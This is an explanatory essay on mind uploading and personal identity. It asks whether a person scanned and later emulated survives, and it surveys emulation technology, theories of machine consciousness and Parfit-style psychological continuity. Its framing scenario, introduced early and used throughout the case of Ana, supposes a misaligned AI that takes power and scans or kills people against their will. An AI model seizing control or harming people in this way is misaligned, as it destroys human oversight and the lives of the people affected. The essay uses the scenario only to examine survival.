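# Whether being scanned and later simulated counts as personal survival

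## The case of a person scanned, stored and later simulated

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which a machine records a person's brain in fine detail and a computer then runs a working model built from the recording. Philosophers discuss it because it bears on an old question about personal identity, namely what it takes for someone who exists at one time to exist at another. Suppose the recording destroys the brain, and the model then talks, remembers and makes plans just as the person used to. It is hard to say whether she survived the procedure or died in it and left behind something very like her.

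Discussions of uploading usually imagine a volunteer, but writers on AI risk have reached the same question of survival by asking what would happen to people if a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) took power. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, his essay arguing that an AI indifferent to people would destroy them, Nate Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save human brain states and sell them to aliens. He later rated such ideas "relatively implausible" but declined to rule them out. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a variant without aliens, in which an AI that cared very slightly about humans might scan their brains and keep them "as just uploads". Soares would still call most such outcomes death, while Greenblatt would decide whether to count them as deaths based on whether the person would accept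 the uploading on reflection. The question underlying both usages is whether the scanned people still exist.

### Scan, storage and run

The scenario has three stages, and centuries could separate them.

A scan is a recording of a brain's structure and state, detailed enough in principle to build a working model of that brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories now map brains after death. They fix the tissue chemically, remove the brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which, which falls well short of a scan as defined here. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are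 flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the exact strength or delay of each connection, or the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. A scan good enough to simulate a person would have to record these too, or enough information to work them out.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing images of one human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. Recent methods compress such data by a factor of up to 128, and anyone keeping scans of billions of people would have an obvious reason to use them. The file does nothing while it is stored, so it is not a working brain.

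To run the file, software represents each recorded neuron with a mathematical model, connects the models according to the scan and updates the network step by step. A robotic or virtual body supplies sensations and carries out movements. It is still unknown whether modelling neurons and their connections is enough, or whether the model also needs to include hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the behaviour of individual molecules.

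A simulation is any running model of a person, however crude. An emulation is a simulation that reproduces the causal workings of one particular brain, so that it does what that brain would have done and for the same reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues, who reserve "simulation" for models that need only match a brain's outputs, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

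Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence of an emulation. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very much like a fly, but its makers call it "biologically meaningless".

By late 2026 no one had faithfully emulated the brain of any animal, let alone a human. The most advanced work was on the fruit fly. In September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring of a male fly's entire brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,700 neurons. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes it as the largest whole-brain connectome to date. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games, but Mineault examined how the demonstrations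 worked and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The head of the startup Eon Systems had announced in March that a fly had been uploaded. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists learning, plasticity and internal state among the things largely missing from its model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that pre-trained controllers in the virtual body produced the walking. The largest volume of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain was still a plan in November 2026, with five years of data collection ahead and doubts about its feasibility. The takeover scenario assumes technology far beyond any present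 laboratory, but this is a weak objection because the scenario also assumes an AI able to seize the world.

### Kinds of uploading

Uploading a person means making an emulation from a scan of them, and the resulting emulated person is called an upload. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes several ways of doing this, though the labels overlap.

Destructive uploading destroys the original brain. In Chalmers's example, a machine analyses a frozen brain layer by layer, much as laboratories now do with fly brains. Nondestructive uploading leaves the brain alive, but would require something like today's functional brain imaging at a resolution fine enough to follow individual synapses, and Chalmers saw no such technology coming. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each attach to one neuron, learn to perform its function and then replace it, until no biological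 neurons remain. This could take months or hours. Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the safest method and bases an argument about identity on it, but it requires a living brain, so an AI with only stored scans could not use it.

The emulation may start at once (instant uploading) or later (delayed uploading). Reconstructive uploading rebuilds a person from records such as brain scans, genetic material, videos, letters and the testimony of friends. When the records are good brain scans, Chalmers sees little difference between reconstructive and delayed uploading. If only letters and videos were available, the result would depend heavily on how well a superintelligent AI could guess the rest.

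In these terms, the scenario that Soares and Greenblatt mention is most naturally destructive and delayed.

### Exactly alike, or one and the same

Two new copies of the same paperback match word for word and page for page, but they are still two books, so if one falls in the bath, the other stays dry. Philosophers say that the copies are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing. A thing can also change its qualities and remain numerically the same. The book that comes out of the bath swollen and wrinkled is numerically the same book that fell in.

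People usually change over time while remaining the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* uses the example of someone who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me." The child and the adult differ in size, knowledge and most of their opinions, but the claim is that they are one human being. Everyday speech can be confusing here because people also say that a friend "isn't the same person" since a divorce or an illness, when they assume that the friend still exists and has changed. Survival in the strict sense means this continued existence, so a person survives an event if some later being is numerically identical with her.

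The distinction is crucial for uploading because the engineering can produce only likeness. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers still dies. Having the same organisation as a person is therefore not enough to be that person. An upload might nonetheless be the person who was scanned, because its history runs back through the file to that person, whereas the twin never grew out of Chalmers's brain. Theories of personal identity differ on whether this is the right kind of history to make the upload the same person.

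### Four questions

"Would she survive as a simulation?" can be read as at least four different questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Someone who asks whether the person survived may be asking whether the simulation is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be it. If it isn't conscious, it seems wrong to say that the person survived, but that conclusion needs an argument, since some philosophers hold that a person can continue to exist in a permanent vegetative state with no mental life.

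The question may instead be whether the simulation is numerically the same person as the one whose brain was scanned. Consciousness doesn't settle this, because Chalmers's twin is fully conscious and is not Chalmers. Chalmers calls the view that destructive uploading is a form of survival optimistic, and the view that it is a form of death pessimistic. A pessimist can accept that the upload thinks and feels.

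A further question is how much it should trouble anyone if the upload is not the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a choice between continuing to exist and being replaced by someone else exactly similar, and raises the question of what reason there could be to prefer the first. Most people care about their own future in a way they don't care about anyone else's. Philosophers use the phrase "what matters in survival" for whatever relation to a future being justifies that special concern. The relation may be numerical identity, or it may be some psychological link that could hold between two different people. If it is a link of that kind, an upload who is not the original might still give the original nearly everything she wanted from staying alive.

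The last question is whether humanity would survive, which doesn't depend only on whether each person does. Humanity outlives all its members every century or so because people have children. The reverse could also happen, at least on the optimistic view. Every person alive at the takeover might survive as an upload, each running alone on a distant computer, with no children, no shared institutions and nobody to talk to. It would then be unclear whether those survivors were humanity or only what remained of it.

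### Ana

The five cases below vary one example to separate these questions. Ana is a healthy woman of forty. A misaligned AI has taken power, and its machines scan her brain against her will. Her refusal makes the scan a terrible wrong and affects how Greenblatt would count her, but it doesn't affect whether a later being is numerically the same person as Ana. The scan is accurate in every case. Any emulation is faithful unless otherwise stated, and whether it is conscious is left open.

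In Case A the scan destroys Ana's brain. The file is stored for 300 years, and then the AI, or whoever has the file by then, runs one faithful emulation. The upload gives her name as Ana, says that she was in the scanner a moment ago and asks what has happened to her sister. This testimony doesn't help to decide who she is, because a faithful emulation does whatever Ana's brain would have done, and so would say the same things whether or not Ana had survived.

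In Case B the scan is nondestructive, and Ana lives for another week before the AI kills her. The file contains nothing of that week. Somebody runs it after 300 years, and the emulation can be identical to the one in Case A. The two cases differ only in what happened to Ana's body after the scan, so anyone who thinks she survives in Case A but not in Case B has to explain how an extra week of her life, three centuries earlier, could make the upload a different person. Anyone who gives the same verdict on both still has to decide what to tell Ana during that week. If the emulation starts while she is alive, the result is a pair like Chalmers's BioDave and DigiDave, a biological original and a digital counterpart who can meet and disagree about who owns their property.

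Case C begins like Case A, with the brain gone and the file in storage, but two emulations start from the file at the same moment on separate computers. Each has an equally good claim to be Ana, a situation philosophers call fission. On the ordinary logic of identity, they cannot both be numerically identical with her, because they would then be identical with each other, and they soon have different thoughts and surroundings.

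Case D drops the assumption that the emulation is faithful. The simulation may leave out Ana's childhood or whole regions of her brain, or it may replace much of the detail with coarse approximations. The AI may also have edited it, so that the upload has Ana's memories but is placid rather than stubborn and bears no grudge about the scanner. These changes range from smaller than the effect of a bad night's sleep to so large that the file contributes very little and the result resembles the model trained on a diary.

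In Case E nobody ever runs the file. Soares's scenario begins this way, since brain states awaiting sale are only data, and it stays this way if no buyer comes. The file could still yield a faithful emulation at any time, as it could in Case A the day before the run. But nobody has Ana's thoughts at any time after the scan, so anyone who says Ana survived must mean that she survived as a recording.

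## Whether the simulation must be conscious, and whether it could be

Ana would have little reason to welcome her upload if there were nothing it is like to be it. Chalmers writes that if all that remains of someone is an upload with no capacity for consciousness, then arguably that person doesn't exist, or has at best "a sort of zombified existence". (A zombie, in philosophy, behaves just like a conscious person but experiences nothing.) His reasoning amounts to a short argument:

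1. Ana survives in a way worth wanting only if some later being is Ana and has the capacity for consciousness.
2. An emulation of Ana's brain may lack that capacity.
3. Therefore running the emulation may not give Ana any survival worth wanting.

The philosopher Wang Huaping (2026) points out in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* that most writers on uploading assume the upload is conscious and begin by asking whether it is the same person.

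### Sleep and coma

The word "capacity" allows for sleep. People in dreamless sleep experience nothing, but nobody thinks they have stopped existing or lost anything important, since they can still wake up. By the same standard, an upload could spend long stretches unconscious without threatening Ana's survival.

Irreversible coma is a harder case because the patient has permanently lost the capacity for consciousness, but her heart still beats and her body digests food. Animalists, who think that each of us is a human organism, would say that she still exists. They would reject the claim that a person exists only while she can be conscious, but they can accept the argument's premise that survival worth wanting requires the capacity for consciousness. Ana could think that she would still exist in such a coma and also that she has no more reason to look forward to it than to being dead. The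 argument therefore can't show that an unconscious upload isn't Ana, only that surviving as one would do her no good.

Ana might still want an unconscious upload to finish her book or look after her sister. Chalmers allows in *The Singularity*, a later reply to his critics, that people can reasonably care whether their projects succeed. But this doesn't show that Ana would survive, since a will could also pay for her sister's care after Ana's death.

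### The fading-experience argument

Most of the dispute is about whether an emulation could be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Biological theorists think consciousness requires living tissue, or something very like it. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, and his main argument for it starts with an imaginary patient who is uploaded gradually.

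Suppose devices gradually replace a patient's neurons. Each device gives exactly the outputs that the old neuron would have given to the same inputs, so the neighbouring neurons and the patient behave as before. If she said she was conscious at the start, she still says so halfway through and when no biological neuron is left. The question is what happened to her experience during the replacement.

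Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a single replacement took her from rich experience to none. The surgeons could go back and replace that component in ten smaller steps. Her experience would then either fade over several steps, which is a different hypothesis, or vanish at one of them, which they could divide again. Anyone who still holds that it vanished suddenly ends up claiming that all her conscious experience depended on one neuron or a tiny part of one.

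The patient's experience might instead have faded. At some stage, she can hear but has no visual experience, or she sees everything in black and white. Yet she still sorts red apples from green ones and insists that her sight is fine, because her behaviour follows from her brain's organisation, which hasn't changed. She reasons as well as ever but is hugely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers imagines a society in which such operations are common and people walk around in this condition "swearing that nothing has changed". He also finds this difficult to take seriously, which leaves the hypothesis that her full experience persists throughout.

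Although nobody replaces Ana's neurons one by one, a faithful emulation of her brain has the same causal organisation as the patient's brain would have after a complete replacement. If that organisation is enough to make the patient conscious, it is enough for Ana's upload too. Whether the patient is still the same person is a separate question. In a companion argument, a switch repeatedly transfers control of someone's body between her brain and a functional duplicate. If the two had different experiences, hers would change at every switch without her noticing. Chalmers concludes that the upload would have the same kinds of experience as the original.

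All this assumes, as Chalmers acknowledges, that functional duplicates of neurons are possible. Each device must match its neuron's behaviour perfectly, and if other parts of the brain matter, such as glial cells or structures inside the neuron, those must be matched too. If any of this behaviour is non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could calculate it, no program could duplicate it. The argument also assumes that a clear-headed person couldn't be so badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers concedes in *The Singularity* that fading experience is strange but not logically impossible, so even if neurons can be duplicated, the argument makes conscious emulations likely but doesn't prove that they are possible.

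The philosopher Ned Block thinks that Chalmers's argument begs the question. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) sets out Block's objection in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He explains that if consciousness depends on biological material, the patient's experience would change as that material was replaced, but she might not notice, because a change in experience isn't the same as an experience of change. This explains how she could miss a gradual change, but when Chalmers's patient is asked what she sees, she also correctly describes, in detail, colours that she isn't experiencing. Anyone who thinks consciousness needs biology has to accept that this could happen, which is easier for those who have independent reasons for their view.

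### Whether silicon can do a neuron's job

Seth puts more weight on the claim that nobody could make the devices. Neurons do much more than pass signals. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons seem to fire to clear metabolic waste, and Seth infers that a silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism. The philosopher Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling gas that drifts freely through cell membranes. A replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. If the devices behave differently from neurons, the patient will eventually behave differently too, and a change in her experience would then not be very surprising.

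In 2025, Seth wrote that such points "do not disprove" the possibility of consciousness in silicon. In January 2026, he argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle" because a perfect silicon equivalent for any part of the brain is impossible. His examples show only that perfect replacement would be extraordinarily difficult, which Chalmers could grant.

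Chalmers had answered a similar objection from the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who argued that neurons constantly adapt and so are not fixed components that a computer could copy. He replied that a simulation can include the adaptation, along with whatever chemistry produces it, and that the extra detail is a difference of degree. An upload's parts also need only approximate the originals to within the brain's ordinary background noise.

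Seth's objection is also stronger against the imaginary patient than against Ana's emulation. The patient needs devices that sit in wet tissue and respond to real nitric oxide, whereas an emulation represents nitric oxide as numbers that the program updates along with everything else. This would take an enormous amount of computing power, but an AI that has conquered the world might have it. A faithful emulation could therefore be possible even if a half-silicon patient isn't. But Chalmers used that patient to argue that the emulation would be conscious, and Seth can reasonably ask why anyone should trust conclusions drawn from a case that the laws of nature rule out. If Seth is right about the laws, that argument for conscious emulations fails, but this doesn't prove that they are impossible.

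### Simulated storms and simulated computers

The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer simulating a mind was no more likely to have one than a computer forecasting rain was to get wet. A simulation reproduces only the formal pattern of a process, and Searle held that producing a mind requires duplicating the brain's causal powers. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) includes a case very close to emulation, in which a man who speaks no Chinese opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the system produces the right Chinese answers. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

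A functionalist can reply that the pipes seem unable to produce experience only because it is hard to imagine billions of them working together, and that a single neuron seems unable to produce it too. Chalmers similarly argues that although nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, nobody knows how neurons do it either, and he sees no difference in principle between them that would explain why only neurons could.

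The rainstorm analogy supports Searle less than it first appears to. Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm isn't wet, but he points out that a simulated computer is a computer. Some properties depend only on organisation, and a good simulation preserves those. Seth accepts both examples but disagrees with Chalmers about whether consciousness is like wetness or like computing, which analogies with weather can't settle.

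When Block discussed the analogy on the Mindscape podcast in January 2026, the host, Sean Carroll, objected that an accurately simulated person standing in the simulated storm would say that she was getting wet. But she would say so whether or not she felt anything. Seth rejects a similar argument because it assumes the disputed claim that computation is enough for experience. Block preferred to drop the word "simulation" and ask whether carrying out a process's computations preserves the process. He thinks it probably does for reasoning, because a machine that carries out the computations involved in reasoning is plausibly reasoning. It doesn't for freezing, because a machine can carry out the computations without anything turning to ice. He doesn't know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing.

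### Physical wiring, living bodies and mortal computers

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects in a physical system, roughly one whose parts constrain each other so thoroughly that dividing the system would lose something. Under this theory, whether a machine is conscious depends on that physical structure, not on the program it runs. As Seth explains, a network in which signals only travel forwards would have no consciousness, while one with the right physical feedback loops would have some, regardless of its material.

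This would make Ana's fate depend on an engineering choice. The physical connections in an ordinary computer running her emulation are those of its processors and memory, however faithfully the software represents her synapses. A machine with components wired together like her neurons might be conscious, while an ordinary computer running the same file might not be, though both would ask about her sister in the same words. Chalmers's imaginary operation can use either silicon circuits inside the skull or a computer that communicates with the brain by radio. He treats the two alike, but for an integrated information theorist the difference could determine whether the patient remains conscious.

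A functionalist can apply the fading argument again to the two machines. If the brain-like components are replaced with ordinary computer components a few at a time, the theory implies that the upload loses its experience while insisting that nothing has changed. Defenders of the theory accept such results because they have never treated behaviour as a reliable sign of consciousness. Their position is consistent, but it depends on a theory that Seth describes as the focus of intense controversy.

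Block and Seth both doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, but for different reasons. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about Block's 2025 paper on conscious "meat machines", summarises his suggestion that consciousness may need the biological processes beneath the brain's computations. In the Mindscape interview, Block distinguished a role from its realizer, the thing that plays the role. Gears and electrical relays can both add, so they are different realizers of the same role, but human consciousness may need a particular kind of realizer. Block suspects that the brain's mix of chemical and electrical signalling could matter. Unlike Seth, he focuses on mechanisms rather than materials, so neurons built from some other chemistry might be enough. A conventional computer running Ana's file lacks both the brain's materials and its mechanisms.

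Seth argues that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, mainly to keep the body alive. On his account, emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like. Even single cells must continually rebuild themselves to stay alive, and Seth thinks that experience grows out of this activity and can't be separated from it. He also argues that brains exist in continuous time in a way that algorithms don't, since a program would perform the same computation even if a million years passed between two of its steps. An emulation of Ana could include her metabolism in perfect detail, but on Seth's view it would only be a description of metabolism and wouldn't keep anything alive.

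The evidence that bodily regulation shapes human experience is much better than the evidence that nothing else could produce experience. Seth says that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether". Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two kinds of biological view and finds neither entirely compelling. One holds that computers lack something, perhaps a metabolism, without which they can't achieve the sophisticated behaviour or organisation that consciousness requires. This objection wouldn't apply to a faithful emulation, which by definition has Ana's sophistication, but someone who held this view would doubt that anyone could build one.

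The argument from mortal computation comes from computer science. Ordinary software is "immortal" in that it can outlive any machine it runs on, because every machine of the right type gives the same results. Getting the same results takes energy, since the hardware has to keep correcting errors. A mortal computer saves that energy by learning to use the quirks of its own components, so what it learns is useless on any other machine and is lost when its own hardware fails. Brains use very little energy, which suggests that if they compute at all, they are mortal computers.

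Wang (2026) argues that consciousness is computation of this kind. Brains burn energy to keep themselves going, and they burn much less under deep anaesthesia or in a coma. Each brain is shaped by its own history and wears out. Wang concludes that uploading faces a dilemma. If the upload runs as ordinary software, it isn't conscious and continuing it is pointless. If it becomes conscious, its consciousness must arise through the peculiarities of its new hardware, and so belongs to the upload and no longer to the person who was scanned.

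Wang thinks gradual replacement doesn't escape the dilemma, because each new component removes some of the physical organisation that made the original consciousness possible. One objection is that neurons constantly replace their own molecules without the person dying. Wang answers that a living brain maintains itself through these changes, while an engineer who replaces its parts interrupts that self-maintenance. It is unclear why this difference should matter so much. If an artificial part did the same job in the same way, who had installed it would make no difference to the rest of the brain. Wang would say that no artificial part could do the same job, but this repeats Seth's objection and needs the same evidence.

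Both halves of the dilemma also have problems. The energy argument shows at most that the brain doesn't compute the way a laptop does. A city-sized computer with ample energy might still reproduce what the brain does. Seth notes that on some versions of functionalism a good enough simulation of a mortal computation would be conscious too, although he adds that the simulation might count as a different computation. The claim that a conscious upload would be someone else assumes that a person can't continue in a different physical system. Anyone who thinks that memory and character carry a person from one body to another will deny this.

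### Ana's chances

An upload's claim to be conscious is no better as evidence than its claim to be the person who was scanned. A faithful emulation will say that it is conscious and describe the colour of the ceiling whether or not it experiences anything.

For AI, Block suggests a better test, which is to train a system on data that contains no first-person point of view and see whether it develops one anyway. This test can't work for an emulation, because Ana's brain already contains forty years of first-person talk. Public agreement wouldn't be much better evidence. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. Seth expects people to be convinced that some machines are conscious when they are not, and compares the impression to an optical illusion that persists even when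 the viewer knows the truth.

Suppose someone has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.5 that the emulation is conscious, and a credence of 0.6 that it is Ana if it is conscious. Ana's chance of conscious survival is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. There is also a 0.5 chance that the emulation experiences nothing, and a 0.2 chance that it is conscious but is someone else. Someone who is optimistic about each question separately can therefore conclude that Ana probably doesn't survive in any way worth wanting. An animalist would set the second credence at zero, since an emulation isn't an organism, and Ana's chance of survival would then be zero whatever the first credence was.

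The figure of 0.5 is in line with Block, who gives even odds on whether the computations or the processes beneath them matter for consciousness. But such estimates can change a lot. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, a forum post, reports that its writer's confidence in computational functionalism fell from about 80% to about 30%. If someone used those figures as the chance that Ana's emulation is conscious, and kept the 0.6, one person's change of mind would lower her estimated chance of conscious survival from 0.48 to 0.18. Surveys offer little help. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 poll of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100, but unlike an emulation, an AI need not copy the organisation of any conscious brain.

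If the AI scans eight billion people in the same way and runs them all on the same kind of machine, whatever is true of Ana's emulation is very probably true of the others. A chance of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that three people in ten survive. On the figures above, there is a 0.3 chance that nearly everyone survives consciously and a 0.5 chance that all eight billion emulations behave like the people who were scanned but feel nothing.

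## Psychological continuity

Suppose the upload in Case A is conscious. It remembers Ana's childhood, has her intentions, and is stubborn about the same things. Many philosophers would conclude that it is Ana, because they think these psychological links make anybody the same person from one year to the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century have held some version of this view.

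### Locke's prince and Reid's officer

The view goes back to the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, who imagined the soul of a prince entering a cobbler's body and bringing with it the prince's consciousness of his past life. Locke claims that everyone can see that the resulting man would be the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's actions". Ted Sider's *The Psychological Theory* opens with this passage.

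According to the memory criterion usually credited to Locke, a past person is you if and only if you can now remember an experience that person had. It is uncertain whether Locke held the criterion in this form. The criterion is too strict, since people forget things they have done. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that he couldn't remember putting on his shirt that morning.

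The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid found a worse problem. A schoolmaster flogs a boy. The boy becomes a brave officer, who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general, who remembers the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On the memory criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. That is impossible, because identity is transitive: if x is y and y is z, then x is z. (George Berkeley had published a more abstract case with the same structure in 1732, as Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, notes.)

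The usual fix is to allow indirect links. The general doesn't need to remember the flogging if he remembers being the officer and the officer, at that time, remembered it. Most adults remember some of what they experienced yesterday, yesterday they remembered some of what they experienced the day before, and so on back for decades. Overlapping chains of memory like these connect the general to the boy.

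Even chains of memory leave out dreamless sleep, which nobody remembers, so on a pure memory view the person in your bed during dreamless sleep last night was not you. Later versions therefore add other links, such as carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. Ana still has her beliefs while she sleeps, which is partly why she has them in the morning. Parfit thought these other links might matter more than memory. He would have preferred amnesia to surgery that gave him a "quite different and obnoxious character".

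### Remembering someone else's life

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler thought any account of personal identity based on memory was circular. People can remember only their own experiences. If the upload says it remembers Ana's tenth birthday, we can't call this a real memory until we know that the upload is Ana, which is what the memory was supposed to establish.

The standard answer replaces memory with quasi-memory, a concept that Parfit took from the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of a past experience if:

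1. she seems to remember having an experience,
2. someone did have this experience, and
3. her apparent memory depends causally, in the right kind of way, on that experience.

Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own past, but the definition also allows a person to quasi-remember someone else's experiences. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice. Paul remembers the same flash and has kept the newspaper that reported it, so Jane should conclude that she is quasi-remembering something Paul saw. This doesn't make her Paul, because the revised criterion requires a great many overlapping connections and she has only a few.

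Gareth Evans objected that someone who received another person's memory traces without knowing it could only guess at what they showed about the past. Parfit accepted this but replied that Jane, the recipient in his example, knows her traces were copied from Paul's brain. An upload that learned about the scan would also know where its memory traces came from.

Anyone who accepts a scan as the right kind of cause can therefore agree that the upload quasi-remembers Ana's birthday without first deciding whether it is Ana. They also have to assume that the upload has a mind, since an emulation that experiences nothing arguably has no impression of remembering anything.

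### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit built his account from two relations, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of particular direct psychological connections, such as the links of memory, intention, belief and character described above. It comes in degrees, since a person today may have several thousand connections to a person yesterday, or only one. Connectedness is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

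Parfit admitted there are many ways to count connections, and he wanted distinctive ones to count for more. All English speakers remember how to speak English, so sharing that memory does little to show that two of them are the same person. Gustafsson cites Anthony Brueckner, who saw no reason why the threshold of one half should have special significance. The exact threshold hardly matters in Case A, where a faithful emulation has nearly all of Ana's connections, but it would matter for scans that lose information.

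Some invented figures show how psychological continuity can hold without strong connectedness. Suppose nearly everyone has about 1,000 direct connections with the day before, so that 500 are enough for strong connectedness. Suppose also that each year Ana loses a tenth of her remaining connections to any given day. After *t* years she has 1,000 × 0.9^*t* left, or about 590 after five years, 349 after ten and 122 after twenty.

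Ana at twenty-five is strongly connected to Ana at twenty, and Ana at thirty is strongly connected to Ana at twenty-five. But Ana at thirty has only 349 connections to Ana at twenty, too few for strong connectedness. Strong connectedness therefore isn't transitive, so it can't be identity, for the same reason Reid gave about memory. Continuity avoids this problem because a chain of strong connections through the ages of twenty-five, thirty and thirty-five joins Ana at forty to Ana at twenty, although only 122 direct connections remain. In an earlier essay, Parfit (1973) defined continuity so that it has no degrees, and on that definition Ana at forty is as continuous with herself at twenty as with herself last week.

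On the same figures, the upload has about 1,000 connections to Ana as she was at the scan when it first wakes, because the stored file loses nothing, whereas Ana at the scan had only 349 connections to herself at thirty.

### Which causes count

Under Parfit's psychological criterion of identity, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no one else is also continuous with that past person. The last condition deals with duplicates. On this view, identity consists only in these facts.

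Ordinary memory shows why psychological continuity needs a condition on causes. Parfit imagines a climber who falls and loses consciousness. His companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but he isn't remembering it, because his impression comes from what his companion told him.

Parfit distinguishes three versions of the criterion. The narrow version requires the normal cause of continuity, which includes the continued existence of the person's brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause.

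On the narrow version, Ana died in Case A because the scanner destroyed her brain. On the wide version, she survived, provided that nobody else has an equal claim to be her, because an accurate scan and a faithful emulation reliably reproduce her psychology. The widest version gives the same result, with the same condition. If the AI's storage system had ruined nearly every file and Ana's had been preserved by chance, she would have survived only on the widest version.

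People who disagree about Case A can accept the same facts about the upload's memories and character, and agree that continuity with the right kind of cause is enough for survival when there is no rival. They disagree about whether a scan and a computer are the right kind of cause. Someone who holds the narrow version has no reason to change their mind if the scan is more detailed, because the detail makes the upload more like the person but doesn't preserve the brain.

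Parfit used an analogy to argue that psychological continuity matters just as much without its normal cause. Suppose artificial eyes send the optic nerve the same signals that natural eyes would, and give a blind person the same visual experiences. Parfit held that even if seeing requires the normal cause, so that she doesn't really see, what she has is just as good. He also argued that the brain matters more than a kidney, which surgeons can replace without ending anyone's life, only because the brain carries psychological continuity. He concluded that if something else carried it equally well, losing the brain wouldn't matter.

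These arguments support the claim that the upload would be as good as Ana more strongly than the claim that it would be Ana. The person with artificial eyes may have everything worth having in sight and still not see in the strict sense. Someone who holds the narrow version could say the same about survival. Parfit himself treated cases like Ana's mainly as evidence about what people should care about.

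Gustafsson's work suggests a reason to think the brain does matter. Some sleeping pills erase memories of the last half-hour before sleep. If memory is the only link that counts, a woman who has taken such a pill is continuous, during that half-hour, with her past but not with whoever wakes up in the morning. Ana is in the same position in Case B during the week after her scan, since the upload will remember nothing of that week. Yet the pill seems harmless, while Ana is about to be killed. The obvious difference is that the woman keeps her brain.

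A defender of the wide version can reply that the woman's beliefs and character also persist through the night, whereas the file records nothing of Ana's last week. Gustafsson thinks this kind of reply succeeds only if the psychological links must run through a continuing brain. His conclusion is about what justifies special concern for a future person, but anyone who accepts it has less reason to treat a file as an adequate substitute for a brain.

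Philosophers who favour psychological continuity disagree about whether a person could survive by being copied. Shoemaker thinks a person could move from one organism to another if a machine copied all her mental states across, and Peter Unger thinks she couldn't. In the student thesis *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines a dying patient who must choose between uploading and a dangerous brain transplant, and recommends uploading. On the narrow version, the patient would have no chance of surviving the upload, so even a transplant with a one-in-ten chance of success would be better.

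Parfit once defended the pure form of the criterion, on which psychological continuity without a rival is both necessary and sufficient for identity, but in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* he said he "wouldn't do so now". By 2012 he held that a future person would be him if that person were uniquely continuous with him because that person had enough of his brain. A person with neither the unique continuity nor enough of his brain would be someone else. In all other cases, he thought, the question of whether the future person would be him had no answer. Case A is one of these, since the upload is uniquely continuous with Ana but has none of her brain.

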